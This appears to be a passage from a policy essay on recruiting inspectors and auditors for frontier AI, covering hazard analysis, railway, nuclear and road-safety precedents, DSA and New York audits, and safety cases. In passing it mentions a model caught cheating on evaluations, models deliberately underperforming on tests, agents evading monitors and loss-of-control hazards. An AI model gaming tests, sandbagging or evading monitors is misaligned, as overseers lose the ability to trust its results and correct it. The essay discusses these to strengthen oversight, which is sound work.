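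The interviewer introduced two methods for about five minutes each, then discussed each for ten. The first was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the interviewer illustrated with a car tyre. The user goes through the functions of a part or process and works out how each could go wrong, then scores every possible failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. The second was system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's work and which the interviewer illustrated with a new surgical technique. The user starts from the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the operation, and looks for instructions that would be dangerous if given wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all.

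The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. Many had been identifying risks through loosely organised brainstorming, and several wanted clearer guidance on what to look for and who had to act on it. Some recognised FMEA as a more orderly version of what they already did. They valued STPA because it starts with the people who could be harmed and considers the model together with the staff and other systems around it. Many said they would want to use the methods early in development, when designs are still easy to change.

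They also found several steps hard to carry out:

- A large model has no clear internal boundaries, so users could not easily list its functions one by one.
- Nobody could give a sound estimate of how likely many harms were. One researcher said that there was no way of knowing whether a risk was 10 per cent likely or 90 per cent likely.
- The analysis needs a known setting, and a large language model may have thousands of uses or none that its developer has defined.
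- Diagrams of who controls what could oversimplify social harms, and users did not know where to draw the edge of the system.

The companies themselves were another obstacle. Product teams earned credit for launching products, and a risk assessment could delay a launch. Some people who assessed risks had no authority to make anyone act on their findings. One product manager thought the two methods were so far from the existing engineering culture that a company would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" and gradually change people's roles. The manager was describing how hard adoption would be, but supporters of hiring safety engineers want companies to make these changes.

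Rismani and colleagues call their results first impressions. The study examined whether AI staff would take up safety methods after a brief introduction, not whether an experienced safety engineer could learn enough about AI to inspect a company. It focused on social and ethical harms, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared. Two of its seven authors, Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart, later wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, so some of the people behind the study were sympathetic to the approach. The interviewees' complaints are still informative. A trained safety engineer would have less trouble than they did drawing a control diagram or deciding where a system ends, but no amount of aviation experience would supply the missing likelihoods or give a general-purpose model a single use.

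### Army engineers on the railways

Britain faced a similar staffing problem in 1840, when a new law required railway companies to report accidents that injured people and allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to appoint inspectors. The board chose officers of the Royal Engineers, a British Army corps, partly because they had no stake in the railway companies. The inspectorate kept recruiting its inspecting officers from the corps until the late 1960s.

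The army engineers proved good at finding dangerous ways of running a railway. By the middle of the century they were pressing for three measures, which they summed up as "lock, block and brake". Interlocking would prevent points and signals from being set in conflict. The block system would keep a train out of a section of track until the previous train had left it. Continuous brakes would let the driver brake the whole train, and later versions came on automatically if the train broke in two. To see the need for these measures, the inspectors had to work out what many accidents had in common, which they could do without experience of building locomotives.

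Railway inspectors also looked past the person who made the final mistake. In 1867 eight people died at Walton Junction, where there had already been a fatal accident in 1862. Captain Henry Tyler had urged improvements after the first accident, but the company ignored him. Colonel William Yolland, who investigated the second, observed that the only person who faced any liability was a signalman with 30 years' service, who was about to stand trial for manslaughter. A small sum spent on the junction would have prevented his error. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe lists much the same idea among Leveson's lessons, that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. Coroners' inquests also looked into railway deaths, but they seldom went beyond the immediate cause unless an inspector helped them.

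In June 1846 the inspector-general, Major-General Charles Pasley, approved the North British Railway's line from Edinburgh to Berwick. Heavy rain that September damaged its bridges and earthworks and put 19 miles of track out of use. Pasley approved the temporary repairs orally, and some of those failed too. A reorganisation abolished his post in November.

Another inspector, Lintorn Simmons, made the opposite choice at Torksey in 1849, refusing to accept a viaduct over the River Trent because he did not trust its new tubular girder design. Members of the Institution of Civil Engineers declared that he was plainly wrong, and there was talk of a parliamentary enquiry. The inspectorate gave way and approved the bridge without changes.

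The Board of Trade concluded from Torksey that an inspector should check a design against the rules that practice had shown to be necessary, and leave responsibility for anything novel to the civil engineer. The board used this argument to defend itself after the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, when critics asked why its inspectors had not seen the faults. Inspectors who move into AI from other fields would need a wider role, because there are few settled rules to check frontier models against and the most serious questions are about whatever is new. A government might well be tempted to limit them to checking rules, but they would then leave out most of the job.

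Good advice was not enough to change the railways either. At first the inspectors could not require a company to change anything, and from 1842 the board could only delay the opening of a new line. Most of their influence over existing lines depended on persuasion. Some of them, including Tyler, did not want stronger powers because they thought these would blur the companies' responsibility for their passengers. Parliament acted after 80 people on a Sunday school outing died at Armagh in 1889. Within two months it let the board require interlocking, the block system and continuous automatic brakes on passenger lines, almost half a century after the first inspectors started work.

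Critics had questioned the choice of army officers long before that. During the Crimean War the government relied on civilian contractors to build a railway to supply its troops, and by the end of the 1850s people were asking why soldiers should inspect civilian railways at home. The inspectorate kept recruiting from the army for another century, and now draws on railway staff and experienced safety inspectors from other industries. Its early history shows that capable outsiders can learn to inspect a new technology, but they learned partly from fatal accidents, which would be a bad way to train AI inspectors.

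### The nuclear navy at civilian power stations

American nuclear companies recruited from a much closer field, the nuclear navy. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, on the recommendation of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all its plants. INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine. INPO also recruited evaluators from the nuclear navy.

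These recruits had come through an unusually demanding system. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, insisted on interviewing and approving everyone who entered it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*. He did the same for the civilian engineers in his own organisation. Officers who passed the interview typically spent about six months in the classroom and another six operating a training reactor on land before joining a ship. The recruits therefore brought experience of running reactors and a habit of treating small lapses as serious.

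INPO set common performance objectives for the power companies. Its evaluators visited each plant, recorded strengths and weaknesses, and rated the site from 1 (best) to 4 (significant operational problems). INPO passed on good methods and common faults to other plants, usually without naming the source, so companies could learn from one another's mistakes without waiting for an accident. However, the public could not see the results, and the industry paid for INPO's work.

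An admiring portrait of Wilkinson from the American Nuclear Society credits his "dogged insistence on excellence" with vast improvements in the country's civilian reactors. Its author had served on *Long Beach*, a nuclear-powered cruiser that Wilkinson once commanded, and was hardly impartial. The federal regulator also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from INPO, or how much of INPO's success came from hiring naval officers. The industry also had a strong motive to cooperate, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country.

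AI companies could copy some of this without recruiting naval officers. They could agree on common objectives, let experienced evaluators rate each laboratory and share warnings about failed safeguards. Rickover's approach to selection would be harder to copy, because he could choose recruits and then train them for months on working reactors. There is no comparable school for AI inspectors yet, and an agency that hired former submariners would have to build one before it could expect similar results.

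### Missy Cummings at the road-safety regulator

More recently, in October 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration hired from another safety field when it chose Missy Cummings as its senior adviser for safety. Cummings, a Duke University engineering professor and former navy fighter pilot, studied how people work with automated machines. The agency was then investigating crashes that involved Tesla's driver-assistance system.

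Cummings argues that human error remains when driving is automated. Some of it moves from the driver to the people who write and maintain the software, and automation can lull the driver into paying less attention. Her experience in aviation was useful because pilots had been handing tasks to autopilots for decades, and engineers had studied what happens when a person who has stopped paying attention suddenly has to take control. The same problem arises when an AI company relies on an employee to watch hundreds of agents and step in if one misbehaves.

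Opponents questioned her impartiality. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla", and Tesla supporters petitioned against the appointment. Critics also pointed out that she sat on the board of Veoneer, which made sensors and other safety technology for cars. A financial tie to a supplier is a conflict of interest, which an official can deal with by giving up the position and staying out of related decisions. Public criticism of a company's product is a weaker reason to exclude someone, because a regulator that ruled out everyone who had found fault with the industry would lose many of its best candidates.

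Her case also shows that recruits from other fields will not always be independent. The Royal Engineers could be neutral about railway companies partly because they had little to do with them. Someone who has studied a new technology closely enough to advise on it has usually formed opinions about its makers, and may have worked for one of their suppliers. AI regulators will face the same problem when they look for safety engineers who already know something about AI.

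### Reactors and language models

The obvious objection to the nuclear precedent is that submarine and civilian reactors are very similar. In both, operators control a nuclear reaction, carry away its heat and keep the fuel cool after shutdown. An officer who moved from one to the other had to learn to run a larger plant and work for a different kind of employer, but much of the physics was the same. None of that physics applies to a language model. INPO's success, if its admirers are right about it, shows only that experts can move between similar machines, which is unsurprising.

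Even a small difference between machines can matter. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under commercial pressure, argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The people involved were aviation professionals comparing two aircraft. A reactor engineer who assumed that an AI safeguard would behave like a familiar shutdown system would be comparing two systems that are much less alike.

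Khlaaf wants AI developers to use system safety, but she gives a technical reason for the same caution. Engineers normally learn what a machine will do by studying its design. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so a safety engineer could read all of a developer's plans and still be unable to predict how the finished model would behave.

The railway case partly answers this objection. Railways were still new when the army engineers came to them, and some engineers misjudged the bridges, but they identified the measures that Parliament eventually made compulsory. Those measures concerned the running of trains, where an observant outsider could see how work was organised, which warnings were ignored and which mistakes recurred. Much of an AI company's work can be observed in the same way. An inspector can find out who can stop a training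 run at night, how long an alarm goes unanswered, and whether managers have ever delayed a release because of a failed test.

The reply does not cover the models themselves. METR needed technical knowledge to catch GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and an army engineer's ability to spot badly run junctions would not have helped much. General competence also did not stop Pasley, one of the early inspectors, from approving works that the rain washed away, even though he was judging earth and masonry, which military engineers had used for centuries.

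General-purpose models create a further problem because safety engineers usually assess a system for a particular use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where officials certify a specific aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Dobbe goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggesting that many safety-critical settings would be better off with simpler systems. If an inspector took that view literally, no frontier model could pass, and the developer would learn little from the inspection about which risks to reduce first.

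The difficulty is smaller if the inspector starts with the developer's own operation. A laboratory that trains a model and runs thousands of agents on its own servers has a location, staff, permissions and people who can shut it down. It resembles a power station or a signalling centre much more than a chatbot with millions of users does. The Hugging Face attack began in this kind of setting, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Experienced safety engineers could do useful work there soon after joining, while learning enough about models to question the evaluators' conclusions.

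## The case for hiring professional auditors, inspectors and investigators

Auditors, inspectors and investigators spend their careers judging whether to believe what managers tell them. Supporters of hiring them for AI work argue that few model testers have this skill, and that a team short of technical knowledge can bring in a specialist for the days it needs one. There are also many candidates, because accounting firms, certification bodies, tax offices and fraud squads train people to check claims against evidence. A government would therefore not have to outbid an AI company for every recruit.

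### Checking one claim

Suppose the imagined company's policy states that it tests every model before staff use it internally. Few outsiders check such claims. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that current external checks largely don't cover internal use before release, although a powerful model can already do harm at that stage through theft, misuse by staff or its own actions.

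An auditor would first turn the policy into criteria, meaning conditions that evidence can show the company has or hasn't met. The criteria have to settle whether a "model" includes an old one after another week of training, whether it must pass the tests or only take them, and whether internal use begins with the first engineer or with the whole company. The auditor sets them before looking at any results, so that nobody can change them to fit the results. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives similar advice about fairness, which the parties have to define before anyone can audit it.

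The company then hands over the testing team's list of 120 models, each with a test report. An experienced auditor would start instead from the server records of which models staff used, and look for a test report for each one, because a model that skipped testing would not be on the team's list. Auditors ask whether evidence is appropriate (relevant and reliable) and sufficient (enough of it). A server log recorded at the time is more reliable than a summary that a manager wrote for the audit.

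If the auditor doesn't have time to check all 120 models, they take a sample. If six of the models went untested, a random sample of 25 would miss all six about 24 per cent of the time, and a sample of 50 would do so less than 4 per cent of the time. The auditor might also pick out the models that went into use just before a big launch, when staff had most reason to skip tests.

The auditor finds two failures in the sample. The test report for a minor update arrived a day late, and the report for a model that could edit the company's own code is missing. Auditors call a failure material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on their report. In financial accounts, they usually express the threshold as a sum of money. AI has no such unit, and a single untested model out of 120 could be material. The auditor would need a specialist's help to judge whether it is.

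Documents may not explain why the test is missing. The auditor interviews the engineer and the manager separately, asks each for an account before showing them the log, and notes where the accounts differ. An investigator who expected the case to reach court would also secure the original log and record everyone who had handled it. Auditors can also watch staff repeat a calculation they submitted as evidence, as Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*.

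The auditor records in the working papers which models they chose and how, what the reports contained, and who said what. Another auditor who has never visited the company should be able to follow the papers from the claim to the conclusion and, if they disagree, identify the exact step where they do.

Finally, under the procedure that Lam and colleagues propose, the company may review the draft for factual errors and for omissions that could have affected the result. It might show, for example, that the missing test was on file under another name. The company has no say over the conclusion. OpenAI had much more control over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, since it could legally block some of the conclusions.

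### Auditors in charge, specialists on call

Lam and colleagues base their whole framework on financial auditing. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor uses public criteria to decide whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard, and publishes at least part of the result. They want auditors to have both subject expertise and formal training in audit procedure and quality control. Much of the writing on AI audits calls for qualified auditors without specifying what they should know. Lam and colleagues mainly specify knowledge of procedure, on the grounds that accountants have already worked out how to teach it.

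Lam and colleagues prefer audits in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks how well it ran them. This is cheaper and means auditors never have to judge their own work. They accept that having the auditor test the system directly may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. All of them work for BABL AI, which sells these audits, so they have a commercial interest in a method that can cover many clients.

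Checking tests is also a different skill from running them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that auditors have to judge whether the evidence as a whole is enough to support a stated claim, and state the limits of that judgement. An image classifier that copes with blurred pictures may still fail in fog. A good engineer could run both tests without asking whether the company's claim also covers snow.

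Gomez and colleagues, who write about audit departments inside AI companies, divide the work much as Stein and colleagues do, but say more about where ordinary audit skills apply. Established audit methods suit governance and need few specialised tools. Auditors of information technology and security can use most of their skills on the systems around a model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Audits of the model itself require AI safety specialists, who are scarce.

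Findings about a model go out of date fastest, while a finding about how the company is run, such as that nobody on the night shift can stop a training run, may hold for years. Professional auditors could therefore produce most of the findings that last. One option that Gomez and colleagues consider is for the company to employ a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists.

The arrangement depends on the auditor knowing when to call for help. If the models recognised the tests and held back, all 120 could have test reports that were worthless. An auditor who took the word "tested" at face value would give the company a clean opinion. Supporters can answer that any sceptical auditor would ask how the company knows its tests work, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. But the auditor would need that knowledge to judge the answer and to think of the next question. A specialist who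 only answers the auditor's queries would be little protection, so the specialist needs the freedom to pursue doubts that the auditor does not share.

An auditor's habit of keeping a distance from the company can also weaken a model test. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes an early review of Anthropic's models by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. To stay impartial, the reviewers told the company little about their methods. After seeing the results, Anthropic concluded that exchanging more information beforehand would have helped the reviewers find more worrying behaviour. That is the company's own view, but it fits what evaluators know, which is that elicitation often goes better with help from the people who built the model.

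### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certificates for individuals

The most detailed official list of what an AI auditor must know dates from July 2025, when ISO (2025), the international standards body, published ISO/IEC 42006 jointly with its electrotechnical counterpart. The standard covers organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which deals with AI "management systems", meaning a company's policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI responsibly. India's accreditation board reproduces the requirements in a checklist for certifiers, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor must have:

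- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the past five years and under a more experienced auditor.

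These rules would suit a data-protection officer who has spent a year on AI projects and some time in an audit team. A nuclear inspector could fail to qualify for lack of IT experience. A researcher who had trained frontier models for ten years would lack only the course and the supervised audits, which might take a few weeks of work. If those minimums are sensible, audit skill is much quicker to acquire than its advocates suggest. The standard requires more of team leaders, who must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three audits, though information security audits can count in place of AI audits during a transition period that runs into 2027.

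The standard requires every auditor to understand AI terminology, the life cycle of an AI system and the client's line of business. Only the team as a whole needs to know about algorithms and machine learning and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, also says that nobody naturally has all the necessary technical, legal, ethical, sector and auditing skills. A certifier may not outsource an audit, but it may sign up an individual employee of another organisation as a technical expert. It could therefore hire a METR researcher for a week but could not hand the model tests to METR.

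Two other rules would be useful in audits of frontier companies. Certifiers may not sell their clients advice on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Before an audit, the client must also declare anything it will not show the certifier, such as source code. If the certifier decides it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. Outside evaluators at AI companies have tended instead to accept whatever access they could get and list the limitations afterwards.

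The standard's scope is narrow, however. ICAEW warns that people sometimes mistake it for a standard for all AI audits, and the certificate must state that it does not entitle a company to label its products as certified. The visits are also short. According to Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, the standard allots 13 auditor days to an AI producer with 126 to 175 people working on AI, which two auditors could complete in under seven working days. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The two jobs are different, but 13 auditor days leave little time to test a model.

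Individuals can also earn certificates. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors started in December 2023 with plans for a code of conduct, a curriculum and eventually a certificate. One of its founders, Shea Brown of BABL AI, told Semafor that most proposals concerned standards and overlooked the people who would apply them. Commercial training bodies have since had their own schemes accredited. PECB (2026) announced in August that the United Kingdom's accreditation service had approved its scheme for certifying lead auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, and TRECCERT has similar approval from the American accreditor ANAB. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers an AI credential aimed at people who already have an audit qualification. Accreditation means that an outside body has examined how the issuer runs its certification, but it does not show that certificate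 holders find more faults than other people. A lead auditor's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is reasonable evidence that someone can audit a management system, but little evidence that they could recognise a model that was underperforming on purpose.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Professional firms have already audited complicated technology under a demanding law. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have proven technical competence, including the ability to audit algorithms, and the platform must provide all the relevant data.

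The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act, on 19 services, came out at the end of 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The exceptions were the reports on X and Wikipedia. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting. Wikipedia hired a smaller specialist, Holistic AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

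The auditors did find breaches. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every report in the first year except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. KPMG (2026) compared the opinions from the first two years:

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, interprets this as steady improvement. The platforms may well have improved, but more lenient auditing would produce the same table.

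The critics mainly complain that the auditors held back on the duties that mattered most. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. Albert reviewed all 19 first-year reports and found that the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law. Only X received a negative opinion on these duties. Four other services received no opinion on some of them because the European Commission was already investigating. The auditors' industry group had advised members to give no opinion in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit for this reason.

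In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) examined the auditors' methods in more detail. He had expected them to explain what each duty required, but in the Facebook report EY copied out the law as its criterion and added Meta's own definition of the disputed term where there was one. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY reported inspecting a single submission to check that people who notify Facebook of illegal content get a receipt, when it could have sent hundreds of notices from test accounts and timed the replies.

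The auditors' treatment of algorithms bears most directly on AI. Recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, are a main source of the risks that the law is meant to reduce. EY inspected documents and code for YouTube's system and checked that the main parameters matched the public description. But it declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, since these might not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports. Holznagel thinks the possibility of malfunction is a reason to look harder, and that the auditors were reluctant to invite outside expertise. This weakens the argument that auditors can always call in a specialist, because these firms had the money, the access and a legal duty to be competent, and still gave no opinion on the hardest technical question.

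Some of the auditors' failures were not technical. The DSA entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling them. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but didn't keep users' choice of it. EY didn't raise the problem, though anyone could have checked for it on a phone in a few minutes.

### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires a yearly bias audit of software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Under the final rule, which took effect in July 2023, an auditor qualifies by being independent, which means having had no part in making, selling or using the tool and having no financial interest in the companies that do. The work has gone to specialists such as BABL AI, which audited a candidate-matching model made by Eightfold AI.

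At a minimum, the audit must compare how often the tool favours people of different races and sexes. If it puts forward 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. Choosing which outcome to count takes judgement, because the ratio could be quite different if the company counted job offers instead of interviews. Lam and colleagues expect an auditor to know enough data science to question that choice.

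An employer can comply by having an audit less than a year old and putting a summary on its website, whatever the ratios turn out to be. The published results therefore give figures but no judgment of whether the tool passed or failed, and the city relies on employers to publish them.

BABL AI tried to make up for this by adding its own criteria. It asks whether someone at the company is accountable for bias and can get the product changed, and whether the company has assessed the risks properly. The answers can improve the ratio calculations. For example, an auditor might learn from the risk assessment that recruiters rarely look beyond the first page of candidates. A colleague checking the ratios would then need to ask whether appearing on that page should count as being selected.

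Lam and colleagues say the auditors learn largely on the job, with little guidance on borderline cases. They also say that companies can shop around for whoever is easiest to satisfy, so a firm that adds criteria or tougher independence rules may lose business. Their admission that the market rewards leniency is somewhat more credible because they sell these audits themselves.

### Whether the criteria were to blame

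Defenders of the profession can argue that both laws gave the auditors too little to work with, and in New York this is largely right. The law there requires a ratio but sets no limit on it, so an audit will produce a ratio regardless of who conducts it. An audit from before the law was also narrow. In 2020 the hiring company Pymetrics paid computer scientists from Northeastern University to examine its algorithm. They found that it selected roughly equal proportions of men and women and of different racial groups, but their audit did not establish whether it picked the best candidates, and better technical skills would not have widened its scope.

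The defence is weaker in Europe. The duties on systemic risk were new and had no benchmarks, and the Commission could later publicly disagree with an auditor who guessed at their meaning. Inconsistency was also a risk. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of the influencer advertising rules at eight platforms. All eight passed, although the auditors had interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Holznagel, however, does not think vague rules excuse the auditors. The law required them to assess compliance, and in his view they could not do that without deciding what compliance meant. If they adopted a platform's definitions, they were checking whether it had followed its own rules.

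FTI Consulting worked under the same law and reached firmer conclusions. It used readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in plain language. It gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and criticised X for not assessing how its own recommender system and moderation policies affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it when FTI asked. FTI's report shows that a professional firm could do more with these criteria than most of them did, though it does not prove that FTI was the better auditor, because X may have broken more rules than other platforms. Albert cautions that even FTI's audit largely measured documents and internal controls.

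What auditors can find at frontier AI companies will depend heavily on who writes the audit criteria. If an audit under the Illinois law only has to confirm that a company did "appropriate" testing, a compliance auditor will probably just check that test reports exist. If the criteria specify required tests and minimum access, and define internal use, the same auditor could find real breaches. Machine-learning researchers and threat specialists should write these criteria, and would need to revise them as models change.

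Recruiters should also look at how candidates have behaved under pressure, which certificates don't show. They could ask to see an adverse finding the candidate signed and the evidence for it, and ask what the client did next. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, then replaced the firm with BDO, which gave no conclusion wherever the European Commission was investigating. X could not replace the Commission's own investigators, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act's transparency rules. People with that kind of enforcement experience may be more useful to an AI regulator than another team of private auditors.

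## Which methods from aviation, nuclear power and rail carry over to frontier AI

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and rail have methods for working out what criteria an auditor should use, and they could bring these methods to an AI regulator. The methods for finding hazards and reconstructing failures have needed few changes to work on AI. Methods that depend on years of records from similar machines are much weaker for AI, because frontier models have no such records.

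### Hazard analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the Leveson method that Rismani and colleagues described to AI staff, looks for instructions that could lead to an accident. Suppose the imagined company's release committee must decide whether to sell access to a new model that is good at hacking. An analyst would work through four steps:

1. Name the losses. A criminal might use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, or a spy might steal it.
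2. Describe the hazards, meaning the conditions in which a loss becomes possible. One hazard is that the public can use a model whose hacking ability is too great for its safeguards.
3. Draw the control structure. The committee instructs the engineers who run the service, and they control what customers can do. Test results, monitoring reports and complaints travel back up to the committee.
4. Take each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA has a standard list of four possibilities, so the analyst doesn't stop at the obvious one.

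| How the instruction could be unsafe | "Release the model" | "Cut off access" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Security teams lack a tool they need to fix their own systems | Criminals keep using a model whose safeguards have failed |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances | The public gets a model that exceeds the policy's limit | A hospital loses the model while using it to fight off an attack |
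| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The launch happens before engineers switch on the safeguards | The order arrives after the damage |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A limited trial runs on after its test results have gone out of date | Access returns before engineers have fixed the fault |

The analyst then asks why sensible people might act in these ways. For example, the committee could approve a dangerous release because the test scores it saw came from an earlier version, before engineers trained the model for another week. Every test worked and everyone followed the procedure, so a search for broken parts would miss the problem. One remedy is to make approval lapse whenever training resumes.

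Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they modelled a typical developer from public documents. They listed six losses and eight hazards, then focused on the hazard that safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe instruction they identified was a shutdown order that comes after the agent has done harm. The order could be late because the company's decision procedure is slow, or because a warning is waiting in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI have described reviewing their agents' work after a session ends, so some delay is likely.

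Carlucci and colleagues also used a companion method to search companies' published policies for jobs that nobody had been assigned. They found someone with authority to widen a model's use but nobody with authority to narrow it. They also couldn't tell who may pause a model or who reports incidents. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, which an inspector could check in a morning of interviews.

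STPA itself needed little adaptation. Carlucci and colleagues had more trouble with a third method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. The method assumes that machines behave steadily, which AI agents do not. It also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA by providing AI-related prompts for each part of a control structure. It covers only a simple structure and leaves systems with many agents for later work. It also excludes alignment and whether anyone should deploy more capable models at all. A release committee could therefore use STPA to decide what must be in place before a launch, but it would still need evaluators to find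 out whether the model is dangerous or deceptive.

It is uncertain how much STPA improves on ordinary brainstorming. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published outline for keeping an untrustworthy AI system under control, and concluded that it can identify causes of hazards that unstructured methods may miss. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, and have not confirmed that the hazards they found occur in practice. A proper test would have two teams assess the same release decision, one with STPA and one without, and compare the real faults each found.

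### Safety cases

A hazard analysis lists things that could go wrong. In a safety case, a company claims that it has dealt with them well enough for a stated use, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

A company might claim that its model cannot help a novice break into a hospital's network, citing as evidence that the model solved only two of ten hacking tasks. That score supports the claim only if the tasks resemble a real attack, the testers drew out the model's full ability and the model did not deliberately underperform. Each condition needs its own evidence. A regulator can challenge any of them, which is much easier than challenging a bare assurance that the model is safe.

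*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain's offshore oil and gas installations came under similar rules in 1992. British train operators also needed safety cases from 1994 until safety certificates replaced them in 2006. The approach suits a new technology because the regulator sets the goal and the company has to show how it will meet it, so nobody needs to write detailed rules for a machine that may change next year.

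The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since written outline cases, including one for a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack and another that relies on controls around the model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, but *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that no frontier company had yet published one. Anthropic's more recent risk reports, one of which METR reviewed in 2026, serve part of the same purpose.

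Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. They mainly object that AI researchers tend to start the argument after the model is finished, and then to base it on testers having found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and bird-strike tests are only one late check. The equivalent decisions for a model include what to remove from the training data and whether to use a design that obscures the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also fault the institute's outline on cyberattacks because it bases one claim directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

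Safety engineers would also have to adjust to how quickly AI models change. An aircraft may keep much the same design for decades, while a developer can change a model within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Safety cases for AI need the same rule. For example, a case that assumes an agent has no internet access should expire on the day the agent gets access.

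Companies also have to decide how much risk to accept. In Britain they must usually make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this principle for AI, because multiplying even a tiny chance of human extinction by a seemingly infinite harm gives no usable answer. But if the harm is unlimited, hardly any precaution is grossly disproportionate, and somebody still has to decide when to stop reducing the risk.

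The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed its safety case the year before and missed how serious the fire hazard was. In the official Nimrod Review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and they treated the job as finished while many hazards remained unresolved. Haddon-Cave was a barrister, so identifying these failures did not require a career in aircraft engineering, although he had technical advice.

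AI companies could easily repeat the mistake, because they can reassure themselves that the last release went smoothly. As a precaution, a second team could argue in writing that the model is too dangerous to release. Feakins and colleagues are unenthusiastic about a similar proposal from AI researchers because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered "risk cases" and rejected them. But they also point out that those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. The second team's argument would accompany the company's own safety case, and seems worth trying.

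### Probabilistic risk assessment

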